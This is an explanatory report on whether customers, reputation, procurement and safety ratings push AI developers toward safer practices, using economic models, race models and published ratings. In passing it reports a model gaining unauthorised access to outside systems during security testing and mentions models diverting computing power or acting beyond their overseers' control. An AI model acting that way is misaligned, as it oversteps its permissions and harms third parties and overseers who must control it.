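# Reputation, customer switching and procurement as pressures on AI developers' safety practices

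## What is market pressure on AI developers, and who applies it?

Market pressure on AI developers is the influence that customers and critics have on the companies that build large AI models. Much of it concerns price and quality, as in any industry, but it can also affect safety. A developer may lose sales or reputation if its systems leak a customer's files or its model helps a criminal break into a bank, and fear of such losses may lead it to take more care beforehand. Market discipline occurs when gaining or losing customers, revenue or reputation, or expecting to, changes how a seller behaves.

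A safety practice is anything a developer does to prevent harm from its models, such as testing a model before release, building safeguards into it, watching for misuse, protecting its files from theft, publishing its known risks or delaying its release. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that testing and research take money and time, and then describe some less obvious drawbacks. A safer product may perform worse (their example is a speed limit on self-driving cars), the company may have to turn down lucrative work, and a rival may reach the market first. They warn that extra sales or avoided lawsuits may never make up for these losses.

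Customers are only one reason for a developer to bear the cost of safety. Courts can award damages, regulators can impose rules, and the people who run a company may not want to hurt anyone. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. A developer's caution therefore doesn't prove that market pressure works unless there is evidence that customers, or the fear of losing them, caused it.

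### Who sells AI, and to whom

The best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. They reach customers in four main ways.

Consumers mostly use AI through apps that are free in their basic form and charge a monthly subscription for more. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists Plus and Pro plans, alongside Business and Enterprise plans for organisations. According to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, businesses included, and about 1.2 billion weekly users, so roughly one user in twelve pays. OpenAI has also begun to earn money from the others by showing them advertisements. Anthropic sells no advertising, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows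 $16.3bn of revenue*, and earns its money from subscriptions and metered use.

The second route is metered use, in which a business connects its own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). The API passes requests to the model and returns its replies, and the developer charges by the amount of text that passes through. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that businesses paid Anthropic $13.1 billion for usage in the first half of 2026, about 80% of the company's revenue.

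Many businesses never deal with the AI developer directly. They buy its models from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, through the account they already use to rent computing power. Amazon, for example, sells Anthropic's Claude to business customers through its Bedrock marketplace (Fortune, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three companies' marketplaces. These companies also compete with Anthropic for users, and Rijo adds that Amazon and Google own stakes in it. Because the three handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales, they could press it harder than thousands of scattered customers could, but Amazon and Google also profit when it grows.

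Government agencies are the remaining group of buyers. They purchase AI for office work and for military and intelligence work, where the question of which uses a developer will permit is much more pressing. Unlike other buyers, a government also writes the laws its suppliers must follow. Nolan mentions that the risks Anthropic disclosed to investors include a continuing legal fight with the US Department of War.

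### Criticism, departure and contract terms

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of what dissatisfied customers can do. They can leave (exit), or complain and try to get the seller to improve (voice).

Public criticism of an AI developer is a form of voice, and it is the only form of pressure that people can apply without being customers. A researcher, journalist or parent who has never paid for a chatbot can still damage a company's reputation, and paying customers may notice. Leaving is exit, which can be complete or partial. A consumer can cancel a subscription, while a business on a metered plan can send half its work to another model without cancelling anything.

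Procurement is the process by which an organisation chooses, vets and contracts with its suppliers. A buyer with enough bargaining power can use it to demand particular practices, for instance that the developer keep no copy of its data or report any security breach within a set time. Such demands are a form of voice (asking the developer to change) backed by the threat of exit (taking business elsewhere), since the buyer can refuse to sign. Once the contract is signed, the buyer can enforce its terms in court. Developers can also set terms of their own, such as forbidding certain uses of their models. An individual subscriber cannot negotiate, and either accepts the standard terms or goes without.

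Customers who cancel a subscription usually don't say why. A complaint includes a reason, but a company can ignore it without consequence unless somebody might leave. Hirschman noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the seller loses the people who would have complained. If the users most worried about a developer's safety record all move to a rival, the developer will hear less about it from the less worried users who remain.

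### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

Suppose a law firm uses a model to summarise its clients' contracts, and a flaw in the developer's storage exposes the contracts to strangers. The firm is harmed, knows it, and has strong reason to look for another supplier. Customers are in a similar position when a model gets a calculation wrong or a service goes down for an afternoon.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that its model gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the company during security testing. The owners of those systems may not have been Anthropic's customers, and a firm using Claude for its bookkeeping that week lost nothing. This is external harm, meaning harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. It includes accidents that hurt bystanders and misuse, such as when a fraudster uses a model to write convincing letters. It also includes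 loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it in ways they cannot stop.

A single fault can harm both customers and third parties. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake defect. Bad brakes endanger drivers, who can buy a different make next time, and pedestrians, who have no purchase to withhold. A car maker that considers only drivers will still fix the brakes, which protects pedestrians too. In AI, the interests of customers and third parties diverge more easily. To adapt another of their examples, a court may buy software to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, but it is the defendants who may be jailed because of a biased estimate. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harms to third parties, since the companies don't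 suffer the consequences.

Some customers use AI to cause harm, and pressure from them works directly against safety practices. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan. Not every breach injures somebody, but a developer that catches these customers sooner loses their revenue sooner.

A disaster that hit most of the population would also hit buyers, so the harm would not be wholly external, but Askell and colleagues note that companies might still give it too little weight. Buyers have a similar problem, because one customer who switches supplier bears all the inconvenience but barely changes the odds of the disaster.

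### Five links from a safety choice to a developer's conduct

When a model disappoints its users, the market can respond within weeks. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on anonymous sources, that OpenAI's annualised revenue (revenue from a recent period projected over a full year) was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That was about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own expectations. The report attributed this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. Several early testers had said publicly that they did not like it, and one would not recommend it over an Anthropic model for coding. If the report is right, users noticed the model's faults, cared about them and had alternatives, and OpenAI would almost certainly have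 learned why growth had stalled.

A safety choice has to travel the same road. For customers to discipline it, five links must all hold:

1. The choice is visible to the buyer.
2. The buyer cares about it.
3. The buyer can leave.
4. The loss hurts the developer.
5. The developer traces the loss to the choice.

The pressure stops if any one of the five links fails. As a rough illustration, if each link held seven times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in six. A developer might, for example, quietly cut the testing of a new model from six weeks to one.

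Hardly anyone outside an AI company would know if it had tested a model hastily. In economists' formal models of an ideal market, buyers know how risky each product is and pay less for the risky ones. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI buyers will ever know this, and compare them to airline passengers, who cannot inspect the software that helps fly the plane. Economists call a product a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is a familiar example, because an owner whose car runs again still does not know whether it needed the new part. Similarly, a user may find a hastily tested model excellent for a year and still learn very little about its risk of a rare and serious failure. Buyers could wait and watch for accidents, but Askell and colleagues object that the first accident might be catastrophic or irreversible.

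A buyer who learned that a developer had skipped a safety test might not act on it. A law firm would be alarmed if the skipped test was for wrong answers in legal work, because those errors could hurt the firm. It would have only moral reasons to object if the test was for whether the model helps with cyberattacks on strangers. Moral concerns do influence some buyers, as they do in the market for fair-trade coffee, but less strongly and less consistently than a firm's own losses.

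Much of Anthropic's revenue comes with no long-term commitment, and many customers can cut their use or end the contract with little or no notice, as Kahn reports from the prospectus. But changing supplier takes money, time and disruption, together known as the switching cost. A company that has built its software around one model has to rewrite its instructions, test everything again and retrain its staff. The cloud marketplaces probably make switching easier, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell both Claude and the GPT models, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, and a customer can change the model while keeping the account. Developers have reason to make leaving harder. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with fixed minimum payments, though by June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted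 work still to deliver, less than its revenue for the quarter just ended. Customers who object to a developer cutting its testing also have no better supplier to switch to on that issue if every rival has done the same.

The financial effect of losing customers depends on which ones leave. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Nolan reports, an average of more than $1.6 billion each. A million cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions would be at most 1% of the paid total. A broad fall in sales would also hurt Anthropic badly, because it has promised cloud companies at least $475 billion for computing power, according to Kahn, and owes much of that even if sales fall. Its fast growth and the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it held in mid-2026 help protect it. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter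 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Rijo, so the company could have lost a tenth of its customers in between and still more than doubled its sales.

That growth also makes it hard to tell why customers left. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers several explanations: trouble over data retention with one model, users' dislike of several others, an impressive competing model called Astra, and possibly the season. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed, and its own managers may have to guess. A developer that foresees a loss and changes course in time doesn't have to explain it afterward, but it does have to guess correctly what its customers would notice and mind. The cause is easier to identify when customers say why they are leaving, or when a buyer's contract names the practice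 it requires, such as six weeks of testing.

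## When does the risk of losing customers make a seller pay for safety?

A developer may expect a safety lapse to drive away customers and still allow it, if the lapse saves more money than the lost sales are worth. Around 1980, economists analyzed the same choice for sellers of ordinary goods, such as appliances and clothing, whose quality buyers cannot check in the shop. Their central result is that a seller keeps quality up only when it has enough future profit to lose.

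### Why the price has to exceed the cost

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagined a market in which no court enforces contracts, managers care only about money, and buyers can punish a seller only by taking their business elsewhere. These buyers tell one another everything at no cost, so a firm that sells one of them a shoddy product loses all its future sales.

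Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing customers does not keep sellers honest under perfect competition. Competition pushes the price of a good product down to what it costs to make. An honest firm then earns nothing beyond its costs, so it has no profit to lose if customers leave. A firm that cheats can sell a cheap product at the price of a good one until buyers find out. Every firm would therefore cheat. Buyers would foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, so good products would disappear even though buyers wanted them.

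A price above cost solves the problem by giving an honest firm a stream of profit for as long as its customers return. The firm will stay honest if that stream is worth more today than the one-off gain from cheating. A higher price also increases the gain from cheating, but the firm collects that gain only once. Klein and Leffler calculated that, at an interest rate of 5%, a high enough price exists unless a cheating firm would expand its output by more than 20 times what it would sell honestly.

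Profits like these attract new firms, which compete for them partly by spending on advertising and other things they could not resell if their customers left. Buyers can take such spending as a sign that a firm will not cheat them, because a firm that cheats loses its customers and the money it spent. Training a large AI model is partly an expense of this kind, since a developer cannot get the money back if its customers leave.

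In Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, the price of a good product must equal its cost plus a premium. The premium is the interest rate times the extra cost of making the product good instead of minimally acceptable. In the published article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), the premium also repays sellers for building a reputation, since a newcomer has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers trust it. According to the working paper, the premium is larger when buyers take a long time to discover poor quality, are slow to change their opinion of a seller, or cannot detect the fault even after buying. Shapiro's example of a hard-to-detect fault is a missing safety feature.

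### A worked example

Suppose a developer sells a year's access to its model at a price p. Each customer costs the developer cL a year without some piece of safety work and cH with it. The interest rate is r. If the developer skips the work, buyers find out with probability q each year, and when they do, a share s of them leaves permanently.

A developer that does the work earns p − cH per customer every year. One that skips it earns more, p − cL, but from fewer customers once buyers find out. The present value of its sales is what all its future income is worth today, with later years counting for less. To find how much of that value discovery puts at risk, multiply the chance that buyers find out at the end of year n, which is q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, by the fraction of the value still to come at that point, which is 1/(1 + r)ⁿ. Adding this up over all years gives q/(r + q). The developer loses a share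 s of that part, so its expected loss, as a fraction of the whole, is

k = sq/(r + q).

Doing the safety work pays if p − cH is at least (1 − k)(p − cL), which rearranges to

p − cL ≥ (cH − cL)/k.

The right-hand side is the saving from skipping the work, divided by the fraction of its business that the developer expects to lose by skipping it. With costs of $50 and $60 and an interest rate of 10%, the required margin varies enormously:

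| Chance per year that buyers find out (q) | Share of buyers who then leave (s) | Expected loss (k) | Margin needed over $50 | Lowest price at which safety pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | $11 | $61 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | $20 | $70 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | $110 | $160 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | $200 | $250 |
| any | 0 | 0 | no margin is enough | none |

Shapiro's formula gives the same $61 when every buyer finds out about skipped safety work and leaves. A developer with a cost of $60 could probably charge the extra dollar. It could hardly charge $250 when a rival that skips the work can supply the same access for $50 and most buyers see no difference.

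Indifferent buyers weaken the incentive far more than ignorant ones do. A developer that keeps skipping the work is almost certain to be found out eventually, after ten years on average if q is 0.1, so slow discovery only delays the penalty, while indifferent buyers never impose one. Published safety ratings could raise q from 0.1 to 1, but if only a tenth of buyers cared, the lowest price would still be $160. If no buyer cares, as may happen when all the harm falls on people other than the buyers, only something other than customers can make the work pay, such as a fine or strict liability (a duty to pay for harm whether or not the company was careless).

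The example assumes that after buyers find out, the developer keeps skipping the work and the customers who stayed the first time don't leave later. This is plausible for external harm, because those customers have shown they will tolerate it. If the developer resumed the work once caught, cheating would be less profitable, and the margin needed in the fourth row would fall from $200 to $110.

Impatience has the opposite effect. A company that expects its market to look completely different in two years will give little weight to customers it might lose in year five, which amounts to a high r. At an interest rate of 100%, the margin in the fourth row rises to $1,100. Fast growth makes future sales more valuable, but Klein and Leffler note that cheating becomes more tempting when new customers who have not heard about past cheating keep arriving, or when old customers forget it. They also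 assume that buyers know which firm sold them the bad product. When buyers cannot tell, they trust the whole industry less, and the guilty firm bears only part of the loss. For instance, the victim of a fraudulent letter will rarely know which company's model wrote it.

Shapiro showed that raising the legal minimum quality reduces the premium needed for high quality, because a seller who cheats then saves less. If the law required half of the safety work in the example, skipping the rest would save only $5, and the lowest price in the fourth row would fall from $250 to $155.

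### Share prices after fraud and pollution

If this reasoning is right, companies should suffer large market losses for cheating the people they trade with and almost none for harming anyone else. Economists have tested this using share prices. They measure how far a company's shares fall when news of misconduct breaks, beyond what overall market movements explain, and subtract fines and other legal costs. They attribute the remainder to lost reputation, meaning that investors expect customers, suppliers and lenders to deal with the company on worse terms. Researchers have applied versions of this method to several kinds of cases, including product recalls, fraud against the US military and environmental violations.

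Companies that deceive their own investors through accounting fraud suffer a large reputational loss. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) adjusted the method to remove the part of the fall in share price that only corrects an inflated price. Of every $100 in lost value, about $67 was lost reputation and less than $9 was legal penalties.

Pollution mostly harms people who buy nothing from the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost significant market value when they broke environmental laws, but that the losses were about the size of the legal penalties. They concluded that the law disciplined polluters and that reputation added little. The asset manager Mirova summarises the study's main figures in *Do polluting firms pay a reputational price, or just the fine?*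 The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the press first reported an allegation. Fines and damage awards averaged $13.2 million in the cases with data, and the cost of cleaning up or complying averaged $93.6 million. When Karpoff and colleagues left out cases that first became public at settlement, legal costs explained all but about a fifth of the fall in value, and that remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Companies that later paid larger fines lost more value, while the type of harm made no clear difference.

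Mirova points out that the data end before social media and mainstream ethical investing, either of which might have made pollution more damaging to a company's reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis on the original data and on more recent cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the part of the fall attributed to reputation was again indistinguishable from zero on average. Legal penalties, the only pressure that had been working, had weakened because they had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

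Comparing fraud with pollution leaves some doubt, because the two offences differ in many ways besides who suffers. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) compared offences with different victims within a single industry, using British financial firms that regulators had punished. At the time, British regulators announced each case only once, at the end, with the full penalty, so the whole share price reaction came at once. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, and it occurred when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors but not when it had harmed third parties. In an earlier draft, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) reported that share prices, if anything, rose slightly when a firm was fined for harming third parties. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, they argued that regulators should therefore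 set much higher penalties for harm to third parties, since the market adds none of its own.

These studies measure what investors expected customers to do, and banks and chemical plants are not much like AI developers. Still, the pattern holds across countries, decades and kinds of misconduct, and it matches the bottom row of the table. It suggests that an AI developer risks losing business if it leaks its customers' files, but mainly risks legal penalties if its model helps someone attack a third party's network.

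### When developers race each other

The basic model has no prize for being first. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their 2019 paper, think that such a prize could undermine incentives that would otherwise work. They argue that a company certain to be first would invest as much in safety as its customers, the courts and regulators gave it reason to. But if several companies are racing, one can improve its position by cutting its safety work, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in the same positions as if none had cut anything, but with more dangerous products.

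Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, industry rules, lawsuits and customers, which together make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They expected AI companies to face weaker versions of all four. They also point out that a developer may misjudge its own product, which customer pressure cannot fix. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and a company that mistakenly believes its model is safe will spend too little on safety even if every customer would leave after an accident.

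Their argument depends on first place being valuable, and they admit it may not be. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. But if AI progress came in a sudden leap, the winner could gain so much power over its rivals that customer feedback would hardly matter. That would be an extreme case of a high r in the worked example.

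*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a formal economic model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. It assumes that firms see enormous value in being first, and that AGI might cause a catastrophe that harms every firm, whichever one built it. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

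In the model, firms race once there are more than a certain number of them, even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of two firms would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 40 by winning. If one firm develops AGI alone, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, so the firm that stays out expects to lose 30. If both race, the chance rises to 35%, and each firm has an even chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. Each then expects to lose 35 and gain 13, a net loss of 22. Both would prefer that nobody build AGI, but neither can avoid the risk by staying out, and racing gives each a chance of winning. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where two of the three authors work, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under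 Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using the mathematics of investment timing and calls the range of conditions in which it occurs the "suicide region".

Customers can leave a careless developer only if they have another one to go to. But in the Chicago model, adding sellers increases the danger. Both can be true, because customer pressure works on faults that customers notice, while the model concerns a catastrophe that no purchase can avert. Breaking up a dominant developer to give customers more choice could therefore make products more reliable but the race more dangerous. Restricting computing power can also increase the danger. In the model, when there are few firms, giving each of them more computing power can lower the risk because some of it goes to safety.

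The model gives a more hopeful result when a firm can convince its rivals that it will move more slowly and carefully. The rivals should then slow down too, and all of the firms may end up better off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about one firm acting alone. In Gan's model, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and they run a 75% risk of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that sets the pace for all three stretches this to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. Gan presents the figures as an illustration and takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting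 group. The developers in Gan's model also don't count income from customers in what they try to maximise, so the model cannot show that customers would fail to restrain a race. It shows only how strong an incentive to race customers would have to overcome.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits. According to Gan's summary, the firms can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high enough. Even without any customer asking them to, firms that face the high risk hold back to protect their own future profits.

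### Does safety sell to corporate customers?

The case for optimism is that businesses want models to have many of the qualities that would also make a catastrophe less likely. A bank that connects a model to its payment system wants it to follow instructions, keep secrets and behave predictably, and will pay more for a supplier that can demonstrate this. If a model diverts computing power to a task nobody assigned, the customer objects because it is paying for that power, while a safety researcher sees an early sign that people are losing control of the model. A developer that prevents such behaviour satisfies both. Companies also have a general interest in avoiding the economic chaos that powerful, uncontrolled AI might cause.

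Developers' own research gives this argument some support. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with better ways of training models on human feedback. That technique began as a safety measure, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult its users, so developers have commercial reasons to improve it. Only one paper was about building small demonstrations of deceptive or otherwise alarming AI behaviour to test remedies, and none dealt with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on either problem.

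The count is two years old, and it covers only the research that companies chose to publish, not everything they worked on. Almost a quarter of the papers were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, perhaps partly because such work is relatively harmless to publish. Delaney and colleagues also left the values of staff and founders out of their analysis of incentives, although reducing large-scale AI risks was among the founding aims of all three companies. Even so, the neglected topics are roughly the ones the economic theory would predict.

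Sceptics reply that a customer has almost no selfish reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 billion could, by choosing the more careful of two developers, lower by one in a billion the chance of a disaster that would wipe it out. The change would be worth $1 to the company, far less than the cost of moving its software to another model. The rest of humanity would receive nearly all the benefit and pay nothing. Directors who care about humanity might still want the safer model, but buying it for that reason would be a form of charity, like choosing a supplier that gives a tenth of its revenue to climate causes. Most procurement departments have little room for that.

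Even a purely altruistic customer might not reward the safest developer. A method for preventing catastrophes does the most good if every developer uses it, so the developer that invents it ought to publish it. But once rivals adopt the method, customers get the same protection whichever model they buy, so it no longer gives them a reason to choose the inventor's. If the inventor keeps the method secret to preserve its advantage, its customers get a safer product but are still exposed to disasters caused by other developers' models.

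The optimists' argument is stronger when one measure protects both the customer and the public, as preventing the theft of computing power does. A business that demands such a measure for its own reasons also protects the public at no extra cost. But developers can often separate the two kinds of protection. For instance, they can test thoroughly for errors in a customer's accounts and only briefly for whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

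## Can buyers tell how safe a developer's practices are?

A company choosing between AI models can learn a great deal about how well they work. Microsoft's online catalogue, where businesses pick models to run on its cloud, has leaderboards for quality, speed, cost and safety. Microsoft bases the quality score on eight public tests in subjects such as coding, chemistry and general knowledge, and measures speed every hour for two weeks. Customers who distrust the leaderboards can try a model on their own data, and will quickly see if it cannot read their invoices, for example.

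Safety is mostly a credence good, so customers can't judge it by trying the model themselves. They have to rely on what the developer publishes, on organisations that grade developers, or on safety tests that someone else runs on the model.

### What developers publish about themselves

Developers report a model's safety tests and known risks in a system card, which some call a model card. The card usually comes out with the model, though some have appeared late or not at all. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, describe the information in these cards as limited and high-level. They point out that companies know the most about how their products fail in use and also have the most to lose by disclosing it. Only 4% of the corporate safety papers they examined dealt with matters such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, or a model's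 false statements, several of which a business customer would want to know about. Commercial motives may not be the main reason for the low share, since the figure for universities was only 6%.

Many developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they will look for and what they promise to do if they find them. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish one that also covers models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic took in $1 million every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. New York and Illinois have also passed AI safety laws. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the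 AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. This helps the regulator, but it helps customers only if the developer also publishes its framework.

These laws give buyers documents to read, and the California fines make the promises in them slightly more credible. But developers that can be fined for breaking their promises also have a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

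A developer can also rewrite its framework after a customer has signed up. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), expert reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of the new frameworks let a developer consider what its competitors are doing.

### Three outside ratings

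Few buyers have time to compare a dozen frameworks, so a trustworthy grade would be useful. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies. For its July 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents, news reports and test results on nine companies and sent each a survey, which five answered. The assessment used 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for extreme risks from future systems), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

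In the 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company scored higher than D+ for existential safety. Since the December 2025 edition, Meta's grade had risen, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic's score barely changed over a year, from 2.64 in the July 2025 edition (*AI Safety Index*, 2025) to 2.66, while xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Small changes between editions mean little, because the institute has added indicators and a new reviewer. The two newest indicators, which cover serious incidents and military use, could have lowered a company's grade even if its conduct stayed the same.

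An overall grade also mixes things that matter to a customer with things that matter mostly to other people. User privacy, probably a law firm's first concern, is one of nine indicators in one of six areas. If the reviewers weighted the indicators in that area equally, privacy would make up about 2% of the overall grade. A firm could look up the detailed evidence on privacy, but the institute says it cannot verify companies' claims. It also cannot judge how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Some buyers may discount the grades because the institute campaigns on AI risk. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any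 particular model performs in use.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only the frameworks. In its December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard, and firm commitments score higher than vague ones. The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 51%, so most could have improved a great deal without inventing anything. In July 2025, the five graded companies in the table below had all scored within two percentage points of their December results.

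| Developer | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | D | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | no framework |
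| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | no framework |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | no framework |

Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the institute's index and just behind it in SaferAI's. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while the broader ratings also credit published research and system cards. SaferAI's method takes the documents at face value, so a developer could earn credit for a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything, and nobody checks whether it keeps its commitments. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The scores predate Anthropic's new framework of February 2026, and SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026.

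Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company discloses on 100 points about how it builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the six whose reports the researchers had to prepare, including Anthropic and xAI. The average score was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. Changes in the questions and the companies covered may explain some of the fall. IBM scored 95, as Aigazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops* reports, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. The models assessed are now dated, since OpenAI's entry was o3 and the company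 has since reached GPT-6.2.

Customers may have had some influence on these scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling only to businesses were considerably more open than the rest. The gap was widest on what goes into a model, such as its training data, where they earned about five times as many points. Business customers have a selfish reason to ask about training data, since a model trained on pirated books might draw them into a copyright dispute. But four companies are a small sample, and IBM's score must account for much of the gap. The index also measures transparency rather than safety, so a developer could in principle earn points by reporting that it had done very little testing.

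If a developer quietly cut its testing from six weeks to one, SaferAI would miss the change unless the developer also rewrote its framework, and the other two raters would depend on the developer to disclose it. Ratings would therefore do much more to help buyers find out about lapses if the raters could inspect developers' work.

### Safety scores where customers choose models

Customers can easily overlook a grade on a nonprofit's website, so a score in the catalogue where they choose their models might have more effect. In June 2025, Microsoft's head of responsible AI told the *Financial Times* that the company would add a safety ranking to its catalogue, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*. Microsoft added the ranking within two weeks, as Liu (2025) announced in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*. In May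 2026 Microsoft still labelled the leaderboards a preview, and it does not recommend previews for production workloads.

The ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests on subjects such as hacking, chemical weapons, harassment and copyright violation. Microsoft switches off the filters that normally screen a customer's traffic, then sends the requests to each model and records how often the model complies. It does not disguise the requests or try to trick the model. The score therefore shows how often a model without filters refuses openly harmful requests. A serious criminal would disguise the requests, and most customers will run the model with the filters on. Microsoft cautions that no single public test can capture a system's full safety.

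Most of these requests concern harm to third parties, so the ranking is a rare case of a seller showing buyers information about such harm. How much it rewards developers depends on how buyers use it. Liu describes a chart of quality against safety and suggests that a customer can pick either the safest model at a given level of quality or the best-performing model that meets a minimum level of safety. Customers who do the latter give developers no reason to exceed the minimum. Microsoft can presumably see which leaderboards its customers open and which models they then deploy, but there are no public figures on whether the safety ranking affects their choices.

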